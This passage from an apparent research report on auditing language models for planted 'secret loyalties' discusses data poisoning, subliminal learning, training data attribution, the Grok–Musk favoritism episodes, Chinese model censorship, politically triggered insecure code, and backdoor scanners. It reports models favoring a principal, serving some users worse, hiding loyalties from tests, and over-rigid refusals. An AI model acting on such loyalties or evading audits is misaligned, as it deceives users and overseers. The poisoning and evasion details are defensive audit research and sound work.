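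A list of possible principals helps a great deal. If the governor's name appears in one document in 100,000, the auditor can search for it and read only about 1,550 documents. Searching for a president who appears in one document in 100 returns 1.5 million. Searching by name also misses any poisoned documents that don't use the name.

A loyalty may need many more examples than a simple backdoor, which would make it easier to find. Lamerton and Roger planted a backdoor with a fixed phrase that worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas their loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations. In a fine-tuning set of 2.5 million, 60,000 would be 2.4%, close to the lowest share they monitored. A more skilled attacker might need far fewer conversations. Souly and colleagues didn't test complex behaviors, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives fine-tuning.

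Developers also filter their data before training. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker can compensate by supplying 1,000 times as much, which would still be only 0.00029% of 100 trillion tokens. But that would be 250,000 documents, and the filter would remove nearly all of them. An auditor who looks through the removed text might well notice so many documents promoting the same governor. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad items to check that nobody has tampered with the filter.

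### When every item looks harmless

Rating examples one at a time can miss a pattern that only appears across many of them. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 3,000 examples of campaign advice, each defensible on its own, but only the governor's staff are ever given the aggressive option. To see this, an auditor would have to group the examples by politician and compare the groups.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied attacks of this general kind. An AI agent received the data from a customer's fine-tuning job and copies of the model from before and after the job. All eight attacks used data that passed ordinary content filters. In one, only 1% of the examples were harmful, and the agent usually missed them when it viewed a few lines at a time. It found them when other models first read the whole dataset in chunks and summarized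 it. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A basic audit cost about $1, compared with about $120 for the fine-tuning job. The attacks weakened a model's safeguards or made it generally harmful, so these figures may not apply to a loyalty.

The agent did worst on an attack that used subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait generates text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait. In one of their experiments, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a model trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

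The trait transfers when both models start from the same weights, because training the second model to imitate the first one's output, whatever the subject, moves its weights toward the first model's. No single number in the list means "owl", so neither a person nor a language model can find the trait by reading it. Later work extends this limit to a wider range of conditions.

Because of this, reading the training data can't show that a model has no hidden loyalty. The governor's assistant could have picked up its loyalty from thousands of harmless math solutions written by an earlier version that was already loyal. To rule that out, the auditor has to find out which model wrote each example and audit that model too.

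### Working backward from a behavior

Once an auditor has seen the assistant favor the governor, they can use training data attribution to look for the examples responsible. Developers already use it for ordinary faults. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up information that originally came from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

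The classic approach, called an influence function, estimates how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here φ measures the behavior, such as how likely the assistant is to recommend threats on the governor's behalf, and ∇φ is the change to the weights that would increase φ fastest. L(z) is the model's error on example z. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z) is roughly how the trained weights would shift if z counted for more, so the score is high when that shift would make the assistant more likely to recommend threats. H describes how the error on all the data curves as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute exactly, and researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

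Even the approximations are slow. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), one took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while a simpler filter, which measures how strongly each example activates a chosen direction inside the model, took 57 seconds. On the same hardware, 155 million documents would take nearly six years with the approximation and about 100 days with the filter. Influence functions also tend to favor examples that share wording with the test question, so a question about the governor and a reporter might mostly turn up news stories about the governor.

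Recording the necessary information during training takes less computation than working it out later. Nautival (2026) did this in *Traceprop*, adding 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. But this kind of attribution was no better at finding planted backdoors than simpler measures, such as how similar the model's internal representations of two examples are.

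*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, compares several methods on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the full mix gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Each method picked 6,000 examples to remove, and the researchers retrained the model on the rest. The last column gives Goodfire's costs for ranking the 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs with similar methods.

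| Method | Share of the bad examples it removed | Harmful answers after retraining | Cost for 378,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads and rates each example | 97.3% | 0% | $500 |
| Probe trained on written examples of the behavior | 76.4% | 2.7% | Not tested |
| Comparing changes in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% | $30, once set up |
| Gradient-based (EK-FAC in the test, a different method for the cost) | 70.8% | 12.2% | $320 |
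| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% | None |

Reading the examples worked best here, but the bad advice was easy to recognize. The examples that look worst don't always affect the model most. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a similar mix, a harmfulness classifier identified bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC picked changed the model's behavior at least as much as removing those the classifier picked. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an auditor should compute influence scores on the suspected model.

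Rosser and Lee had much less success with behaviors that nobody had planted. They tried to remove seven habits that OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, including a liberal lean and friendliness toward the Chinese government. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing the top 10% of examples worked no better overall than removing a random 10%. The liberal lean even appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that many of these habits were already present and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Their experiments used a small sample of the data and a form of training that used little compute, but an auditor who can't trace a slant to particular examples should still consider that it may have entered before fine-tuning.

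Goodfire had more success with a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2. After training on the preference pairs, the model started to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers compared the model's activations on its answers from before and after this training, then looked for pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Filtering the data by source worked better. Twenty AI models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst reduced the behavior by 84%.

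### Finding out who added an item

Access to the training data can make tests of the model far more effective. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, the agent could find a backdoor's trigger in the training examples, then try it on the model. Agents that could only view the data reached an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.563 for agents that could only question the two models. An auditor of the governor's assistant might learn from the data that the loyalty appears only when the user works for the party.

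With good records, the auditor can also find out who added the examples, which no test of the model can reveal. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the address and download time of every web page, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every change to the data. They also want storage that nobody can overwrite and a rule that more than one person must approve changes. Such records could provide much better evidence of intent than anything the assistant writes. For example, an auditor might discover that 5,000 conversations about the governor arrived in one upload, from one employee's account, the night before training began.

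Tracing the data may still lead only to an anonymous web page or a stolen password. An insider could also train the model on unrecorded examples, so the auditor has to check that the recorded data is what the developer used. The auditor can't do this simply by repeating the training and checking for identical weights, because two runs on the same data don't normally produce them.

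## Telling a planted loyalty from an accidental bias

An auditor who finds that a model favors someone still has to work out why. The best-known case is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Within a day or two, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

When data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 sources it cited concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports reproducing this behavior on the first try by asking which side the model supported and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, wrote in its reasoning that his stance "could provide context," and answered "Israel."

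The behavior wasn't consistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine." When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok didn't refer to Musk when someone asked about the best type of mango. But when the news agency AFP asked whether we should colonize Mars, Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main answer, according to SpaceDaily.

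Grok's system prompt, which it would print on request, didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it searched for his views when asked for its own. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, thought Grok might be treating "you" as xAI's leadership. Tim Kellogg, a software architect, said the behavior seemed "baked into the core" of the model, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

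xAI's explanation, on July 15, was close to Willison's. The company said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Two days earlier, The Decoder had found a note in the updated prompt saying that xAI didn't want this behavior and was working on a fix to the model itself. xAI now added an instruction to answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the change.

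This explanation is plausible, and Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behavior, but outsiders couldn't confirm it. If xAI's staff had rewarded Grok during training for agreeing with Musk on contested subjects, users would have seen much the same searches, and questions about mangoes would still have had ordinary answers. The fix doesn't settle the matter either, because an instruction to disregard Musk's views could suppress the searches whatever their cause. To decide between the two explanations, an auditor would need the training data, the instructions for scoring answers and the staff's messages, and xAI hadn't published even a system card.

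Outsiders could still have told Grok that another company had built it, as Lehr and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and then checked whether Grok looked up that company's chief executive instead. Nobody seems to have published this test for Grok 4.

### Praise for Musk, and later cases

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly on X. It said he was fitter than LeBron James, more intelligent than Albert Einstein and the greatest person in modern history, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Many of the posts soon disappeared.

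Something had evidently changed since January, when Grok's replies to users described Musk as not a good person, as Morris (2025) reported in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*. The praise of Musk appeared within days of the Grok 4.1 update, and seemingly only on X. When a reporter asked the private chatbot to compare Musk with James, its reply rated James's physique as much better, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. If that comparison is typical, the cause was probably specific to the X version, such as its prompt or the posts it retrieved. xAI's published prompts didn't explain the praise, and they included an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

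Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or users manipulating Grok into praising him, but Engadget pointed out that many of the questions were straightforward. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* described Grok as "reprogrammed" to rank Musk first at everything, apparently judging from its answers alone. There is little evidence for either explanation. The praise embarrassed Musk, so it is a poor example of a model competently serving his interests, but a clumsy attempt to make Grok more respectful could easily have produced it.

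Some of Grok's later slants were public. In March 2026, Musk and xAI openly promoted Grok 4.20 as less "politically correct" than its competitors (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). The Convovo study of October 2026, in which Grok usually picked Republicans, is harder to interpret. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that its choices depended heavily on what it found online. But the researchers also found that some requests to Grok carried extra instructions they couldn't see (Begeek, 2026, *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk*). Those instructions might be formatting rules or political ones.

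### Innocent sources of favoritism

A model can favor a party simply because that party's material is easier to find. Miyazaki and Hall had five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI recommend one of eleven Japanese parties to invented voters and collected 36,300 observations. The websites a model could read affected its recommendations. According to Stanford FSI, a model might retrieve pages from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classify the site as ordinary news media. Adding search results from X moved the recommendations further left. An auditor who looked only at the recommendations might suspect a planted loyalty, even though the models were just relying on the sources they could reach.

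The people who rate answers during training can introduce a bias too. Suppose slightly more than half of them are convinced by forceful advice about reporters when it concerns a governor they admire. A reward model trained on their choices learns this small preference, and further training against the reward model can exaggerate it. This can happen even if every rater is only giving an honest opinion about which answer is better.

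A model may also become loyal to its maker because it knows who built it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several reasons. Serving the chief executive is a simple goal for a model that already knows which company built it, and may be a good stand-in for whatever the training rewards. Loyalty to one's creator is also common among the people and fictional characters in the training text.

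Laws can have similar effects. A developer may train a model to follow a government's official line because the law requires it, and DeepSeek's weaker code on politically sensitive topics may be an unintended side effect of such training. Or suppose the governor threatens to sue over a false accusation, and the developer adds a filter that blocks any criticism of the governor. The filter is deliberate, undisclosed and useful to the governor, but its purpose is to protect the developer from a lawsuit. Someone who saw only the blocked answers couldn't tell the filter from a secret loyalty.

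Safety training can also generalize too far. Google's Gemini once refused to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Elon Musk called this alarming, but Grok gave the same kind of answer, as Thalen reported in *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner*. Both models much more likely learned a rule against insulting transgender people too rigidly, although either refusal, taken alone, looks like fanatical devotion to one person. An auditor could check this explanation by substituting another name.

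When several companies' models share a slant, similar data or training methods usually explain it better than a saboteur at one company, although poisoned web text could also reach them all. For example, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all leaned left to varying degrees in a Washington Post test that Wulfsohn (2026) describes in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*.

### Evidence that could separate the two

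Selectivity is the easiest thing to measure. In November 2025, according to Gizmodo, Grok agreed with a theory about the fall of Rome when a user credited it to Musk and disagreed when the user credited it to Bill Gates. This swap test had only one control, so it is weak evidence of selectivity.

An accidental bias can be as selective as a planted loyalty, especially when it favors the model's own maker. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that the more prominent the principal is in the training data, the weaker the evidence that someone planted the loyalty. A preference for Musk, for example, could be accidental, because the training text of any large model mentions him constantly. A strong preference for an obscure engineer who managed the training data would be much harder to explain as an accident.

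Active concealment is stronger evidence of a planted loyalty than a denial is. For example, the governor's assistant might write in its reasoning that threatening the reporter would help the governor but is too risky during a test. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon suggests looking at the probabilities a model gives to actions it doesn't take, which could reveal that it seriously considered helping the principal and then held back. Accidental training pressures could in theory produce this kind of scheming, but an ordinary bias would not.

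Grok 4 showed little sign of concealment. Its visible reasoning included the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered," according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. This is evidence against a carefully hidden loyalty, but weaker evidence against a carelessly planted one, because someone who rewards a model for agreeing with Musk may never think to train it to hide its reasons.

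A model that tries harder when the principal has more at stake is doing more than expressing a liking. The Mars answer fits this pattern, since colonizing Mars is a central goal of Musk's company SpaceX. But Musk is one of the best-known people on the subject, and even an impartial researcher might read his posts. A better test would separate what the principal has publicly endorsed from what would benefit the principal. Suppose the governor publicly supports a disclosure law that would expose the governor's donors. A model that copies the governor's opinions should support the law, while one that serves the governor's interests might look for ways to weaken it. Even an attempt to weaken the law wouldn't prove that someone planted the loyalty, because training could accidentally reward a model for pursuing someone's interests.

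Odd activation conditions can be more revealing of a planted loyalty. A model that obeys its principal's instructions needs some way to recognize the principal, perhaps a password or private knowledge. Ordinary training is very unlikely to make a meaningless string of characters activate favoritism toward one governor. But a condition can look odd and still be innocent. Grok's different responses to "who do you" and "who should one" seemed strange until people realized that only the first asks for the model's own opinion. An auditor should give more weight to a condition that has nothing to do with the subject and helps keep the behavior hidden.

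If a bias appears suddenly at one training stage, the auditor knows where to look but has little evidence of intent. Accidental biases can also appear suddenly, since every update changes many things at once. Deliberate changes can also have mixed results. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions in a New York Times test, and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData (2025). Musk had publicly said he was working on making Grok less "woke." An auditor who saw only the answers that moved left might have inferred the opposite aim. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the favoritism appeared after one small batch of data and disappeared when the developer retrained the model without it.

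Records of who changed what are the best evidence of intent. xAI could attribute the February 2025 change in Grok's prompt to one employee, which it could not have done by testing Grok's answers. Public records also help. After the July fixes, Willison (2025) could follow successive edits to the published prompts, including one that added "even when asked" to the end of an instruction about Grok's identity.

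Even so, a log shows what someone did, not why they did it. An employee could say they built a loyal model for research and its transcripts accidentally leaked into the training data. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* doubts that this excuse would survive scrutiny if the loyalty seemed designed for stealth. An innocent mistake can also leave a record of an unusual upload, but it is less likely to involve a bypassed review, a disguised file and a message explaining how the principal will benefit.

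### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a planted loyalty. A swap test flags 90% of those models, but also 20% of innocent ones, because innocent favoritism is common. The auditor then finds a second piece of evidence, which appears in half of the models with planted loyalties and 1% of innocent ones, so it is 50 times as common in the first group. The table starts with 100,000 models.

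| | Planted | Innocent | Chance that a model in this row is planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the swap test | 90 | 19,980 | 0.45% |
| Flagged, with the further evidence | 45 | about 200 | 18% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

final odds = (1/999) × (0.90/0.20) × 50 ≈ 0.225

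Odds of 0.225 correspond to a probability of 0.225/1.225, or about 18%. That justifies an investigation, but the innocent explanation is still more than four times as likely. To reach 95%, the auditor would need another independent piece of evidence that is about 84 times as likely if the loyalty was planted as it is if the bias was accidental.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of how common planted loyalties are. If 1 model in 100 had one, the same evidence would give a probability of about 69%, and if 1 in 10,000 did, about 2%. Nobody knows the real rate, so an auditor should report how strong the evidence is and show the probability for several starting estimates.

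Independence matters just as much. A second swap test doesn't count as new evidence if the same accidental bias would make the model fail both. If, after allowing for this overlap, the auditor judged the further evidence to be only 5 times as likely with a planted loyalty as with an accidental bias, the final probability of planting would be about 2%.

Favoritism toward a model's own maker is a particularly weak sign of a planted loyalty. Finke and Casper found it in models from four of seven companies. If 57% of models without a planted loyalty showed this favoritism and 90% of models with one did, finding it would raise the probability of a planted loyalty only from 0.1% to about 0.16%. An auditor might reasonably start from a higher estimate for Grok, because people at xAI had already altered its prompt without approval. But the auditor should expect accidental favoritism toward Musk to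 be common too.

### Whether intent should matter

Intent matters for deterrence, because the threat of punishment may stop a person but has no effect on a training process. The cause also affects what the developer should do next. If a bad reward caused the favoritism, the developer can correct the reward and retrain. If an employee planted it, the developer has to revoke that person's access, check the other models they worked on, and assume the employee may have altered the logs.

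A planted loyalty is also more likely to come with someone ready to use it. An executive who discovers that a model is accidentally loyal to them may report it and help fix it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* generally expects this, though it guesses that at least two heads of AI companies would side with such a model.

However, the party worker who follows the assistant's advice and threatens a reporter is in the same trouble whether or not anyone intended the advice. Developers can also easily deny intent by blaming users, a rogue employee or an accident of training, and outsiders usually can't check. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, planted ones will be easier to pass off as accidents. A rule that applied only to proven planting would also give developers a reason to keep poor records.

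Different decisions should require different evidence. A large, repeatable bias toward the governor should be enough to require the developer to disclose it, warn users and fix it, whatever caused it. Accusing an employee or executive of planting it should require much more evidence, and an 18% probability is far too low. Whether the bias was planted or accidental also matters less once the developer knows about it. If managers learn that the assistant protects the governor and quietly leave it that way because the governor is useful to them, they are keeping the bias deliberately, even if it began by accident.

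## Auditing Chinese open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and users elsewhere want to know whose interests they serve. Suppose a campaign builds the party worker's assistant on one of them. The assistant might refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. It might write less secure software for a Tibetan charity than for other customers, or contain a hidden function that a Chinese intelligence agency can switch on.

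Researchers have documented political censorship in detail. The evidence of worse service for particular groups comes mainly from one company's study. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a hidden function that a state planted. Public debate often treats evidence of one of these problems as evidence of all of them.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. In 2024, 238 services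 completed this registration with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

Chinese officials are open about the policy. Between April and July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign against AI misuse and publicly reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive material.

This censorship therefore only partly fits the definition of a secret loyalty. It is deliberate and serves a specific principal, but the law behind it is public. It can still mislead users, because a censored answer rarely mentions the law. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

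### The US government's evaluations

The best-known tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did. V3.1, the newest of the three, echoed them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

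In December 2025, CAISI published the average share of CCP talking points that answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with in four languages. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

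CAISI's 2026 evaluations have concentrated on capabilities and security. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, contains no test of political alignment. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes the spring evaluation of V4 Pro as a comparison of capabilities. CAISI also reported on Kimi K3's skill at exploiting software flaws. The newest Chinese models therefore seem to have no official political alignment score to compare with Kimi K2 Thinking's.

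CAISI is not a neutral judge. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI also decides which narratives count as misleading. But independent researchers using other questions have found much the same thing, which makes its results harder to dismiss.

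### Independent studies

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

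Missing training data doesn't seem to fully explain why Chinese models refuse more often on these subjects. Decades of censorship have removed much of the relevant text from the Chinese internet, but if that were the whole explanation, the models should do much better in English. They refused less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between countries was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules. However, it also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't show that regulation caused the differences.

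A swap test gives stronger evidence. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

| Models | Refused for China | Refused for a foreign democracy | Refused for an invented place |
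|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organize people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. The gap held even when the request supported the government, with refusals at 54% for rallying support and 24% for expressing an opinion. Ordinary caution about politics wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Research on Chinese social media has found a similar one, with censors more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

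Comparing average refusal rates between countries was much less informative. Liu and colleagues also found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Censorship without refusals

An auditor who counts only refusals will miss many evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and foreign countries was 42 points smaller than in English. But in Chinese the models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. They sometimes recommended official channels, for instance, or gave advice too qualified to be much help. Counting these evasions as refusals widened the gap again, though not to its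 size in English.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) also found few outright refusals from DeepSeek, but the model's written reasoning and final answers often diverged, especially on prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilization. Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. Their reasoning seems right for a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, but less so for one that answers fluently and leaves out information.

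Small samples can also mislead. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), an initial eight-item test suggested that eight models censored Western subjects more than comparable Chinese subjects, but the pattern disappeared with 32 items.

That study also suggests a way to tell political censorship from ordinary safety training. Chinese models refused even the plain factual question of what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more likely to refuse as the wording became more extreme, as one would expect from a model trained to avoid harm.

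### Downloaded weights and hosted services

A Chinese company's own chat service may add a second layer of censorship outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied five services in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They sent each one 80 potentially sensitive queries in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the service and the browser.

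They found filters that acted on the user's question, on search results and on the finished answer. Filters on questions were very consistent, while filters on answers were much less so. In some cases the service had already sent nearly all of the model's answer to the user's computer before filtering software separate from the model replaced it with an error message.

Services for developers have such filters too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often models complied with requests involving benign claims and claims critical of China. Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often when the claims were critical, and Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. Even if the blocked prompts count as refusals and the model would otherwise have complied with all of them, the filter accounts for only 27.5 of the 64 points, and the model for the rest.

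Downloading the weights removes the company's filters but not what the model learned in training. It's less clear how much of this passes to models trained on a Chinese model's output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1's censorship transfers to such models. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model derived from it described "internment-type facilities." CTGT, the company behind the test, makes such derived models, so it has an interest in showing that they are free of censorship.

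CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. The campaign should therefore test the version it plans to use.

### Less secure code for Tibet

In November 2025, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when told that the customer was connected to a subject sensitive in China. CrowdStrike found that the model produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no such subject, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

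CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, one of which had no added words. It ran every combination five times, for 30,250 runs per model. The added words were irrelevant to the tasks and included references to American companies, the Islamic State and customers in Taiwan, so the researchers could compare groups disfavored in China with other sensitive or unpopular customers. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, which rules out DeepSeek's hosted filters as the cause.

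The headline increase of almost 50% is relative. The absolute increase is about 8 percentage points, or roughly one more vulnerable program in every 12. Each version of the prompt had only 250 runs. If the baseline also had 250, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, gaps produced by chance would be unlikely to fall on topics as predictable as Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

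An AI judge scored the code. In 85 sampled responses, it agreed with a human reviewer 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. That is good enough if the judge's mistakes are random. But CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the added words from the judge, so the judge may have scored some code more harshly because it mentioned a persecuted group.

DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning sometimes included a statement that helping the group "might be against policies," followed by a detailed plan for the code, yet the model still refused. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

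CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the weaker code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow party values may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which affected its coding. This explanation is plausible but untested. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about new threats, but that is no reason to reject data that others can check.

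Lawfare's article adds that a Western open model had a baseline rate of 16%, but it summarizes CrowdStrike's study rather than replicating it. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. This is useful support, although the same team ran the test and used the same judge. Since the weights are public, an independent group could repeat the study with the customers' names hidden from the judge.

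### What backdoor scanners can find

CrowdStrike began with words it had reason to suspect, but a scanner looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the behavior. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for open-weight models. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor.

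The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, which often include fragments of the poisoned examples. It extracts strings that keep recurring and scores each candidate trigger x with

L(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is how much attention the rest of the prompt gives to the candidate. H is the uncertainty of the model's output, adjusted for empty or repetitive text. D is how likely the model's usual answer still is with the candidate in the prompt. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger tends to score low on all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a predictable, unusual answer. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any changes its behavior enough.

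The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor.

These are good results for a tool that starts with no hint. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers had planted nearly all the backdoors themselves through fine-tuning. The scanner also wouldn't have flagged what CrowdStrike found. It treats insecure code as a sign of a backdoor only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities, and mentioning Tibet raised that rate by 43%.

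Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet." A loyalty triggered by the meaning of a situation may leave no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it.

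Even auditors who know a model's hidden behavior may be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer what kind of situation activates a known behavior. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

Backdoors in a large model can be hard to find even with full access to it. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and challenged the public to find them, with the complete weights available. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, lists sending the models a wide range of prompts among the approaches that "didn't quite work."

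### Has anyone found a state's backdoor?

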